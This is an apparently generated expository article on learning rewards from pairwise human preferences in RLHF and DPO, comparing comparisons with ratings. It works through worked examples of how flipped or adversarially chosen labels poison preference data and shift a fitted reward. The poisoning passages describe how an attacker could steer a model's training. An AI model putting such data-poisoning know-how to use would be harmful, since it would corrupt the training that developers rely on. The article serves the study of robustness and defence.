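# Learning from corrupted pairwise human preferences, and how comparisons differ from ratings

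## How pairwise choices are turned into a reward, and how they get corrupted

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people value from the choices they make. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage in training chatbots and other large language models. Developers show a rater two outputs for the same prompt and record which one the rater judges better. They use many such judgments to estimate a reward, a number meant to express how good an output is, and then train the model to produce outputs with a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) attributes the method's appeal partly to convenience, because people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

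Some recorded choices are wrong because raters click the wrong button, misjudge a technical answer, or are paid to vote against their own opinion. Each comparison records a single bit, whether the first or second output is better, so a wrong label is always a reversed one. How much a few reversed labels can change the reward depends on how developers fit it and on who or what determines which labels are reversed.

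### From choices to a reward

PRISM is a dataset of feedback on language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries. One prompt asks who the South African president is, and Liu and colleagues reproduce two of the answers. The model Flan-T5-XXL gave an outdated answer, "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 gave a cautious answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Suppose there were also a third, bare answer that gave only Ramaphosa's name. Suppose too that ten raters compare each pair of answers, making thirty comparisons in total. The cautious answer beats the bare one 6 times out of 10 and the outdated one 9 times, and the bare answer beats the outdated one 8 times.

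To turn them into rewards, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a reward r and makes the probability of a win depend only on the reward gap Δ between the two answers:

P(first beats second) = σ(Δ), with Δ = r(first) − r(second) and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The link function σ is the logistic curve here. A gap of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Other increasing curves also work if σ(Δ) + σ(−Δ) = 1, so that the two chances add up to one. The probit model, for example, uses the cumulative normal distribution.

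The likelihood of a dataset is the probability that the model assigns to all the recorded choices together. If the choices are independent, it is the product of σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the rewards that maximize this product, or equivalently its logarithm. With only two answers, the fitted reward gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first answer's wins to its losses. The gap is ln(6/4) = 0.41 for cautious against bare, ln(8/2) = 1.39 for bare against outdated, and ln(9/1) = 2.20 for cautious against outdated.

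These gaps do not quite add up. If the cautious answer is 0.41 above the bare one and the bare one is 1.39 above the outdated one, the cautious answer should be 1.79 above the outdated one, but the direct comparison gives 2.20. Since each answer gets only one reward, the fitted rewards cannot match all three gaps exactly. With the outdated answer's reward fixed at 0, the likelihood is highest when the bare answer's reward is 1.51 and the cautious answer's is 2.00. The model then predicts win rates of 62%, 82% and 88%, against the observed 60%, 80% and 90%. The log-likelihood is −15.0, compared with −20.8 if all three rewards were equal. At this maximum, each answer's expected number of wins under the model equals its observed number: 15 for cautious, 12 for bare and 3 for outdated. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fitted rewards depend only on these totals.

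Setting the outdated answer's reward to 0 was arbitrary, because adding 7 to all three rewards would leave every gap, and so every probability, the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that two reward functions give the same choice probabilities if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. So if an answer to one prompt has a reward of 2 and an answer to another has 1.5, we can't tell from those rewards which answer is better. Ratings on a common scale are at least meant to allow that comparison.

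A reward model computes the reward from features of the prompt and the answer, rather than fitting a separate number for every possible text. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = η·φ, and the fit becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, as Liu and colleagues point out. In practice, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on the same likelihood. Either way, all prompts share the same weights, so a wrong label on the South African question also changes the estimated reward of other answers with similar features.

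Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same likelihood to a policy, meaning the language model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of the last RLHF stage, which is to maximize the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref. The optimal policy gives each answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the reward gap between two answers to the same prompt, leaving the Bradley-Terry model with β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. DPO trains the policy by maximizing this model's likelihood. With β = 1, a reward gap of 2 between two answers means that the ratio of their probabilities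 is e² ≈ 7.4 times what it was under the reference. DPO has no separate reward model between the labels and the policy that could be inspected or repaired.

### What counts as a loss

How to measure the damage from bad labels depends on whether the data are complete before learning begins. With a fixed dataset, the standard measure is the suboptimality gap, which is the value of a target policy minus the value of the learned one. A policy's value is the average true reward of the outputs it produces. If the fitted rewards above are the true ones, a target policy that always gives the cautious answer has value 2.00, a learned policy that gives the cautious and the bare answer equally often has value 1.76, and the gap is about 0.24. How small the gap can become depends partly on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the behaviour of the policies being evaluated. If raters never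 saw anything like the target policy's outputs, more labels of the same kind will not help.

In online learning, the learner chooses which options to compare. In a dueling bandit, it picks two options each round, learns only which one won, and uses the result in later rounds. (A "bandit" is a problem of repeated choice under uncertainty.) In the contextual version, each round also brings new information, such as a prompt, and the best option depends on it. Performance is measured by regret, the total reward lost over all rounds compared with always choosing the best option. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) defines the regret for a round as twice the best reward minus the sum of the rewards of the two options shown. Showing the cautious and outdated answers gives a regret of 2.00, and showing the bare and outdated answers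 gives 2.49. Showing the cautious answer against itself gives zero regret, but the result is random and gives the learner no information. A good algorithm keeps total regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Regret can be defined without a reward function. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) uses a fixed set of options and a table of win probabilities, and assumes only that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. The loss in each round is the average of the winner's margins over 50% against the two options shown. When the cautious answer, which is the winner here, is shown with the outdated one, the loss is (0 + 0.38)/2 = 0.19. The other options can beat one another in a cycle, which no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce.

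For methods that do estimate rewards, one more quantity matters a great deal. The slope of the link function is the rate at which the win probability responds to a small change in the reward gap. The slope bound κ is its smallest value over the gaps that can occur. For the logistic link the slope is 1/(2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)), which is 0.25 for equal answers and falls off quickly on both sides. Di and colleagues restrict features and weights so that each reward lies between −B and B, and gaps therefore between −2B and 2B. That gives

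κ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)),

which is about 0.105 for B = 1, 0.018 for B = 2 and 0.0025 for B = 3.

A small κ means that lopsided pairs reveal little about the size of the gap. Moving from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1 raises the better option's win rate from 50% to 73%, which a few dozen comparisons will usually show. Moving from 5 to 6 lowers its loss rate from about 67 in 10,000 to about 25 in 10,000. Without a limit on the rewards, the fitted gap can grow without bound. If the cautious answer had beaten the outdated one ten times out of ten, with no other data, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap went to infinity. But κ describes the worst case, and close pairs keep a slope near 0.25 however large B is, so a guarantee with a factor of 1/κ may be far too pessimistic for a dataset made up mostly of close pairs.

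### Where the wrong answers come from

The table lists the main assumptions researchers make about wrong labels. The assumptions differ in what determines which labels are wrong, and in how much information that selection can depend on.

| Corruption model | What decides which labels go wrong | Kind of real event |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random flips, flip rate q | Chance, at the same rate for every comparison | A mis-click, a lapse of attention, a software fault that swaps the two answers |
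| Flips that depend on the pair | Chance, at a rate that varies from pair to pair | Two answers that are hard to tell apart; a question beyond the rater's expertise |
| Corrupted fraction ε of a fixed dataset, labels only | An adversary who can read the dataset and reverse up to that share of its labels | Colluding or bribed raters; an intruder who edits the labels |
| Corrupted fraction ε of a fixed dataset, labels and outputs | An adversary who can also rewrite the outputs in the affected comparisons | A public preference dataset that somebody poisons before release |
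| Flip budget C online, weak adversary | An adversary who commits to up to C reversals before the learner picks its pair | Fake votes or fraudulent clicks scheduled in advance |
| Flip budget C online, strong adversary | An adversary who sees the pair and the true answer, then decides, up to C times | A user who reads both answers on the screen and deliberately votes for the worse one |

A flip is a label that records the opposite of the rater's preference. The single rater who chose the outdated answer over the cautious one may have meant it, and the Bradley-Terry model already predicts about 12% of such votes. Flips add errors to this disagreement. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adopts the simplest account, in which each label is independently reversed with a probability q below one half. The expected recorded win rate is then q + (1 − 2q)σ(Δ). With q = 0.1,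 the cautious answer's 88% win rate against the outdated one becomes 80%, and no answer, however strongly preferred, can have an expected recorded win rate above 90%. At q = 0.5 the labels are random and nothing can be learned from them.

Assuming a constant flip rate makes proofs easier, but people probably don't mislabel every comparison at the same rate. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists annotation errors and limited expert involvement among the ordinary sources of noise, and a lack of expertise will cause more errors on a question about tax law than on one about South African presidents. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the flip probability vary with the example and estimates it from features.

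Unreliable raters also don't produce a constant flip rate, even when their reliability never changes. A common model, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the reward gap by a reliability factor for each rater. A rater with a factor of 0.25 chooses the cautious answer over the outdated one 62% of the time instead of 88%, the same result as randomly flipping 34% of choices. The equivalent flip rate is 37% for the closer pair, cautious against bare, and 22% for a gap of 5.

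An adversary is a different matter, because the errors no longer average out across pairs. Go back to the thirty comparisons. Random flips at 10% would reverse three labels on average, one per pair, and the expected score between the cautious and the bare answer would hardly move, from 6–4 to 5.8–4.2. An adversary with ε = 0.1 also has three reversals, but can spend them all on the cautious answer's wins over the bare one. The score becomes 3–7, the win totals become 12 for cautious and 15 for bare, and the two fitted rewards change places exactly: 2.00 for the bare answer, 1.51 for the cautious one. (Two reversals would have been enough to put the bare answer ahead.)

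*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker even more freedom. The attacker inspects all N comparisons and may change up to εN of them in any way, including both the labels and the outputs. This model is meant to cover both malice and the subjectivity of crowd-sourced raters, and it does, because honest mistakes are one of the patterns an attacker could choose. However, a method built for this setting must also guard against arrangements of errors that careless raters would almost never produce.

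It is less clear how many comparisons a real attacker would need. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cites one result that attackers may have to add many poisoned comparisons to mislead RLHF, and another in which they steer training towards a chosen policy by reversing a small, carefully selected subset of comparisons. The results concern different attacks, so they need not conflict. The second attack is more worrying for anyone who relies on outside raters, because it leaves the prompts and outputs unchanged.

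The online budget C comes from work on ordinary bandits, where the learner receives a numerical reward for a single option. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced it, motivated by click fraud, fake reviews and email spam, and defined C as the sum of the largest alteration in each round. Di and colleagues consider flipped labels, where every alteration has size one, so C is the number of flips. Saha and Gaillard instead add up the altered results of all duels that involve the Condorcet winner, including duels the learner did not choose, so one round with K options can add as much as K − 1 to C. Equal values of C in these two papers therefore do not mean equal amounts of tampering.

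Other symbols also change meaning between papers. From here on, q is the rate of independent random flips, ε is the fraction of a fixed dataset that an adversary may alter, and κ is the smallest slope of the link function. Chowdhury and colleagues write ε for the flip rate and γ for the slope bound, and use κ for a measure of coverage. Mandal and colleagues use ε as it is used here, but their κ bounds the slope of the inverse link, so it is roughly the reciprocal of the κ used here, about 9.5 for B = 1 and 405 for B = 3. A bound that grows with their κ therefore expresses the same difficulty as a bound that grows with 1/κ in Di and colleagues. Saha and Gaillard use both Δ and "suboptimality gap" to refer to a win probability minus one half, not to rewards or policies. The literature does not always separate random noise from deliberate attacks, either. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization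 under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* lists the method of Mandal and colleagues among defences against random noise, although their attacker reads the whole dataset before altering it.

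## What a comparison tells a learner that a rating does not, and the reverse

A developer can ask a rater which of two outputs is better, or show one output at a time and ask for a number, say from 1 to 100. The two formats fail in different ways when someone falsifies the answers, but they also differ when every answer is honest and correctly recorded.

### What cancels within a pair

Raters use the same scale differently. Suppose Anna rates the cautious answer about the South African president at 90, the bare one at 85 and the outdated one at 60, while Ben, who is harder to please, rates them at 60, 50 and 20. They agree on the order, but if Anna rates only the outdated answer and Ben only the bare one, the outdated answer comes out ahead, 60 to 50. If either of them had compared those two answers directly, the bare one would have won. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and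 colleagues, 2026) describes how an average of ratings mixes up the quality of the items with the way each rater uses the scale.

One can model a rating as b + a·r + noise, where r is the reward, b is the rater's generosity and a is how widely the rater spreads the numbers. When one person compares two outputs side by side, b is the same for both and cancels. The factor a remains, but it is positive, so it can't reverse the order of the two outputs. Drift cancels too, because a rater who becomes stricter over an afternoon has the same lower b for both outputs in a pair. With ratings, subtracting each rater's average removes a constant b, but this requires many ratings per person on comparable outputs, and a single average won't remove a change in strictness partway through.

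It is less clear how much ratings drift in practice. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot answers on a 1–100 slider and found no trend over a session of 20 pairs. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a PRISM rater who gave the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The paper attributes 57% of such inconsistencies to content on which people have no stable opinion, 32% to questions that they can reasonably judge from conflicting points of view, and 9% to apparent confusion about the task. A comparison might not have helped this rater, because it cancels out changes in how the rater uses the numbers but not changes of mind about what makes a good answer.

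People sometimes reverse their comparisons when they repeat them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Reversals at this rate can occur even if no one's standards change. A rater who picks the better answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will pick the same side twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A Bradley-Terry model with a constant gap of 1.39 between the two responses' scores therefore predicts the same figure, if ties are ignored.

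Some biases affect only one answer in a pair, so comparing the two does not cancel them. Broukhim and colleagues found that raters favoured whichever answer they read or heard second. Developers can randomize the order so that no output benefits on average, but the bias still adds noise.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison yields at most one bit. A rating from 1 to 5 could in principle yield 2.3 bits and a rating from 1 to 100 could yield 6.6, although much of that may be noise. A single comparison also leaves out how far ahead the winner was, so a 10-point difference and an 80-point difference would produce the same entry in a dataset of comparisons. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, raters scored the answers and also said which one in each pair they preferred, with the option of a tie. When those who read the answers as text picked a winner, their ratings of the two answers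 differed by 42 points on average, with a median of 34.

A comparison also omits how good the two outputs are overall. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the rater's generosity, but it also cancels any quality the outputs share. Rewards fitted to comparisons are therefore determined only up to a constant for each prompt.

Comparisons don't determine the constant that can be added to the reward of every answer to a prompt. This matters little for training a model on a given set of prompts, because the constant doesn't affect which answer is best and cancels in both regret and the suboptimality gap, which are differences between rewards. But the constant is needed to decide whether an answer is good enough. If "Jacob Zuma" and "Nelson Mandela" are both wrong answers, a rater who has to choose between them will still pick one, and one will get a higher fitted reward, just as it would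 if it were right. A developer who wants a chatbot to admit ignorance when all its candidate answers are poor, or who wants to know which kinds of question it handles badly, needs a fixed reference point. Ratings supply one if raters agree on what the numbers mean. Comparisons with a standard answer of known quality would also supply one.

### How much one answer is worth

Fisher information measures how sharply data pin down an unknown quantity. If each of n independent answers carries information I about the reward gap, the best achievable standard error is about 1/√(nI). Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison carries

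I = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)),

which is the same as the slope of the logistic link, and so 0.25 at most. Now suppose that a rater instead gives each output a rating, with independent noise of variance s² in each. The difference between the ratings has variance 2s², so the pair of ratings carries information 1/(2s²), whatever the gap.

When the reward gap Δ is 0, one comparison is as informative as two ratings if the rating noise variance s² is 2, with noise measured in the reward units of the Bradley-Terry model. When Δ = 3, the better output wins 95% of the time, the comparison's information is only 0.045, and the two are equally informative at about s² = 11. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.25 takes 64 comparisons if the outputs are equally good and 354 if the gap is 3. With ratings of noise variance 2, 64 pairs of ratings are enough in both cases. Comparisons are therefore most informative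 for close pairs, and the case for ratings grows stronger as the gap widens.

Some people rate more generously than others. If one person rates both outputs, their generosity cancels out of the difference between the ratings, as it does in a comparison. But if different people rate them, the variance of their generosity adds to s², which makes ratings less informative relative to comparisons.

The break-even point also depends on whether one counts pairs or answers. Rating two outputs takes two answers, while comparing them takes one, so with only two equally good outputs and the same number of answers in each format, the break-even point drops from 2 to 1. With d outputs of nearly equal quality, all compared with one another equally often, it is 2(d − 1)/d, or 1.8 for ten outputs. It rises towards 2 as d grows because comparisons with other outputs also provide information about the two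 in question.

None of this settles which format to use, because s² depends on the people and the task.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

There is a simple argument that an estimate from comparisons can never beat an estimate from ratings. Anyone who has two ratings can see which is higher, so ratings can be turned into comparisons. But no transformation of data can add information, by a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality.

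Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the unstated assumption that people compare two items by rating both in their heads and subtracting. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and in each one randomly assigned each of 100 workers to a rating version or a comparison version. In one task, workers saw circles inside boxes and either estimated what fraction of the box each circle filled or chose the larger of two circles. To measure errors the same way in both versions, the researchers converted ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

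Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published a later version of the results:

| Task | Errors, comparisons | Errors, ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
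| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The tagline and search-result tasks have no correct answers, so their error is the share of answers on which workers disagreed.

Comparisons had the lower error in six of the seven tasks. This counts against the simple argument, because people who compared two things by subtracting private ratings would make as many mistakes as comparisons derived from ratings. The advantage is large only for circles and piano notes, perhaps because seeing or hearing two things close together helps people perceive them but doesn't help them count misspelled words. Ratings did slightly better for taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's prose. In the 2014 table,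 comparisons did better on taglines too, with a 29% error against 31% for ratings, and ratings had a 46% error on city distances, compared with 20% in the later table.

The reported times are medians for a whole task, and workers in the comparison version saw the questions in pairs. If each question appeared in only one pair, these workers had half as many answers to give, which alone would explain most of the time savings.

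Errors in single answers matter less than the accuracy of the final estimate, so the researchers also estimated the qualities of all the items from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, and repeated this 100 times. They could do this for three tasks, and comparisons gave the better ranking in all three. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order, was 0.55 for comparisons against 0.09 for ratings on city distances, 0.51 against 0.30 on piano notes, and 0.28 against 0.13 on spelling. The squared error of the estimated qualities was clearly lower for comparisons on distances (0.17 against 0.33), less clearly so on piano notes (0.44 against 0.51), and practically the same for both formats on spelling (0.358 against 0.350). This error measure favors comparisons a little, because in the 2014 paper Shah and colleagues rescaled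 both sets of estimates to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the error, which supplies the overall scale from outside the data.

They explain the pattern by the noise in single answers. Comparisons do better when they are much less noisy than ratings, and ratings do better when the noise is similar, because they carry more detail. This explanation matches the 2014 error rates, in which city distances had by far the widest gap between formats. It matches the later error rates less well, because the gap was three points for distances and two for spelling, yet the results of the fit differed widely between the two tasks.

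### Why the amount of data drops out

Both papers also examine whether the choice of format should depend on how much data one plans to collect. At least in the statistical model they use, coarse one-bit answers don't need very large samples to catch up, and they don't fall behind when there are many items.

In that model, a rating is the item's quality plus normally distributed noise of variance s². The first item wins a comparison if its quality minus the second item's, plus normally distributed noise of variance v, is positive, which makes the link function a probit curve. If n ratings are spread evenly over d items, averaging the n/d ratings for each item gives an expected squared error of s²·d/n. This is also the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any estimation method can guarantee. For n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the minimax error per item lies between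 c₁·v·d/n and c₂·v·d/n, where c₁ and c₂ depend on how widely the qualities can spread relative to the noise, but not on n or d. Both errors are proportional to d/n, so which format has the smaller error depends on the noise levels. Shah and colleagues therefore advise collecting a few answers in each format on questions with known answers, estimating the noise in both, and choosing a format on that basis.

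The theorem is a very loose guide to choosing between comparisons and ratings. Even in the most favourable case, where the items lie close together relative to the noise, the 2014 constants are c₁ = 0.0002 and c₂ = 80. Comparisons are then provably better only if the noise variance of ratings is more than 80 times that of comparisons, and ratings only if it is less than a five-thousandth. Every realistic case lies in between. A large-sample calculation like the one above gives a more useful boundary. For many items of nearly equal quality, comparisons are better if v is below about 1.27s². If people compared items by subtracting two private ratings, v would be 2s² and ratings would be better. Comparisons are therefore better only when people judge a pair more consistently than they judge its members one by one, as the Mechanical Turk workers apparently did in most of the tasks.

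Comparisons, unlike ratings, also require choosing which pairs to show. In 2015 Shah and colleagues proved that the total squared error over all items can be as low as order d²/n if raters compare every pair, or if they compare every item with one common reference item. If the pairs form a chain, with each item compared only with its neighbours, the worst-case error is at least of order d³/n, because errors accumulate along the chain. If the items split into groups that are never compared with each other, no amount of data will place one group relative to another.

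### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) argue in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that reinforcement learning from comparisons is, for the most part, no harder than reinforcement learning from numerical rewards, even though comparisons leave out a lot of information. They prove this by building an interface between the raters and an ordinary learning algorithm that needs a numerical reward for everything it tries.

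The interface starts with a class of candidate reward functions and a baseline output. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new output, the interface checks whether the remaining candidates give roughly the same difference between that output's reward and the baseline's. If they do, it returns that difference without consulting raters. If they don't, raters compare the new output with the baseline m times, and the interface inverts the link function to turn the win rate into a number. For instance, 82 wins in 100 become ln(82/18) = 1.52. The algorithm receives this number as the reward, and the interface discards candidates that fit the collected numbers too badly.

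With this interface, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in as many trials as it would need with real rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons grows as D²/(κ²g²), where D measures the complexity of the class of reward functions, κ is the slope bound and g is the largest reward error the algorithm can tolerate. The number of trials does not appear in this expression, so running millions of trials does not require millions of human judgments.

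The theorem assumes that the link function is known, that its slope stays above some κ > 0, that the true reward is in the class, and that the algorithm tolerates small errors in its rewards. Wang and colleagues consider the last assumption mild, since many standard algorithms already satisfy it and others can be modified to do so. They show by example that the conditions on the link function are necessary.

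Suppose the best of three outcomes beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. With the logistic link, rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 fit these figures. A different link, made of straight lines, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now the learner must choose between the middle outcome, whose reward is 0, and a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth −0.024 with the logistic rewards and +0.005 with the others. Even someone who knew all the win rates exactly could not tell which choice is right. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which would make the certain outcome better in both cases.)

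Suppose raters compare three outcomes in pairs and the better one always wins. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these results, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second. The learner could get only the order of the outcomes from perfectly consistent raters, because the only evidence comparisons give about the size of a gap is how often the weaker option wins. Ratings don't depend on inconsistency, and they become more informative as raters become steadier.

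A nearly flat link requires more comparisons for the same reason. For the logistic link with gaps of up to H, the factor 1/κ² is 26 when H = 1 and about 22,600 when H = 5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the worst case. Their proof also treats the m answers to a repeated question as independent. One person asked the same question 100 times will mostly repeat the first answer, so in practice m answers require close to m people.

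So "not more difficult" refers mainly to the number of trials. In the simplest case, a finite table of N combinations of situation and action, the number of trials grows in proportion to N, while the number of comparisons grows in proportion to N²/κ². Trials may be the larger expense for a robot that wears out with use, but human judgments are likely to cost more for a chatbot, which can produce answers cheaply. The theorem also doesn't show that a comparison gives a learner as much information as a rating.

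All this assumes that a reward exists. No reward can reproduce preferences that run in a cycle, so for these Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner. This is a policy, possibly randomized, that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. Finding one means solving a two-player game in which each player tries to produce the preferred output, so the problem no longer reduces to learning from an ordinary reward.

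### Both formats from the same raters

Shah and colleagues collected comparisons and ratings from different workers. Several studies from 2026 collected both from the same people, so differences between groups of raters don't affect the results.

Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people judge how well captions described images. On average, they were quicker and agreed more when they compared than when they rated. The researchers also trained one model on ratings and another on an equal number of comparisons, using an existing dataset of 15,646 captioned images. The model trained on ratings was slightly better at reproducing the average human scores by Kendall correlation (0.812 against 0.804) and more clearly better by linear correlation (0.908 against 0.876). Since the dataset consists of ratings, the comparisons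 were presumably derived from those ratings rather than made by people who saw two images together. If so, the test measures the small loss from training only on the order of the ratings, but not any gain from people judging more consistently when they compare.

Ratings of chatbot answers are noisy. Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers, and collected eight to ten ratings of every answer. Half the raters read the answers and half heard them in a synthetic voice. A single rating of a written answer had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 would mean that all the variation came from the answers and none from the raters or chance. The average of about nine ratings reached 0.74. For spoken answers the figures were 0.31 and 0.81. We can't tell from the study whether the same people's preferences were more reliable than their ratings. The researchers found almost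 no agreement between raters on which answer was better, but they recorded each choice by the answer's position, and the order varied between raters. Two people who preferred the same answer could therefore count as disagreeing.

Language models that act as raters have trouble with scales too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Qwen2.5 and Selene-1 gave rejected answers average ratings between 7 and 8 out of 10, not far below those of the preferred answers. When a model rated the same answer repeatedly, at least one rating in five differed from its most common rating for that answer. Pairwise questions avoid the crowding at the top of the scale, but they don't make a judge consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models' scores and pairwise choices frequently contradict each other, especially on hard questions.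 In the same study, 20 graduate-level students compared answers to 50 questions, and their choices contained many contradictions and violations of transitivity. But different students judged the two orders of each pair, so part of this is ordinary disagreement between people.

In the largest of the matched studies, by Zhao and colleagues, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The paintings were in three categories, with five experts for each. For each quality, each expert scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 and compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 for rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings from ratings. The rankings from comparisons agreed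 more in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities.

Each expert made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, which would make any ranking more stable. The researchers say the advantage remains when they equalize the number of judgments. The rating scale may still explain part of the advantage, because an expert who rates 50 paintings on a five-point scale must give many of them the same score. The 1–100 slider in Broukhim and colleagues' study would have been less prone to such ties.

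Zhao and colleagues also needed ratings to put the three categories of painting on a common scale, because no expert ever compared a landscape with a painting of flowers. They converted the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5, using a few paintings on whose ratings the experts closely agreed as anchors. The anchors also made the scores depend less on the choice of statistical method. Two methods, one of them a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties, produced scores from the same comparisons that differed by 0.157 points on average with the anchors and 0.282 without them.

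## How a flipped comparison and a falsified rating each mislead the learner

A falsified rating can be any number on the scale, whereas a comparison can only be falsified by reversing it. Either kind of false answer changes the loss, the quantity that developers minimize to fit the reward, and so moves the minimum. How far the minimum moves depends on how strongly the false answer pulls on the reward and how tightly the honest answers constrain it, both of which differ between ratings and comparisons.

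### The push from one false answer

The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes with respect to the weights. A fit is complete when the gradients from all the data points add up to zero, so a false answer's push on the weights is how much it changes that sum.

Take ratings first, with a linear reward r = η·φ, where φ is an output's feature vector and η holds the weights. Least squares gives a rating y the loss ½(η·φ − y)², whose gradient is

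(η·φ − y)φ.

If someone changes a rating from y to y + c, the gradient shifts by −cφ, and minimizing the loss pushes the weights in the direction of cφ. The formula doesn't limit c. A missing decimal point that turns 8.5 into 85 pushes the weights by 76.5 times the feature vector. If the software rejects ratings outside a scale from 0 to 1, c can be at most 1 in size.

For a comparison, let v be the first output's feature vector minus the second's, so that the reward gap is Δ = η·v. Let o be 1 if the first output won and 0 if it lost. The loss is −o log σ(Δ) − (1 − o) log(1 − σ(Δ)), and with the logistic link its gradient is

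(σ(Δ) − o)v.

Changing o from 1 to 0 adds v to the gradient, and changing it from 0 to 1 subtracts v. The weights affect the gradient only through σ(Δ), which the flip doesn't change, so the shift doesn't depend on them. If the current fit gives the cautious answer about the South African president an 88% chance of beating the outdated one, an honest win contributes −0.12v to the gradient and the flipped label contributes +0.88v. If the fit gave it a 50% chance, the contributions would be −0.5v and +0.5v, which also differ by v.

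*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the same property for DPO with a log-linear policy, in which an answer's probability is proportional to e^(θ·φ) for some weights θ. The gap in the DPO loss is then β(θ·v) minus a constant from the reference policy, so the flip shifts the gradient by βv or −βv. Since the length of this vector can be computed before training, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* uses it to decide which comparisons to discount.

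Language models are not log-linear in a fixed set of features. Yang and colleagues show that for a general policy, the shift is β times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which changes during training. If developers fit a separate linear reward model, the shift is constant. But this describes only the reward model's weights, and the error's effect on the final policy depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

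If feature vectors have length at most 1, a false rating on a scale from 0 to 1 shifts the gradient by a vector of length at most 1. A flip in a linear reward model can shift it by up to 2, because v is the difference between two such vectors. So when the scale is bounded, a single false rating can't shift the gradient more than a flip can. It can also shift it much less, because a rater can change a rating by only 0.05, while a flip always reverses the whole comparison.

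### Four labels in a hundred

It is easiest to see how the push changes the estimate with a single pair. Suppose raters compare two outputs 100 times, their honest labels match the true win rate exactly, and someone then reverses four of them.

| Honest record | Record after four reversals | Fitted gap before | Fitted gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
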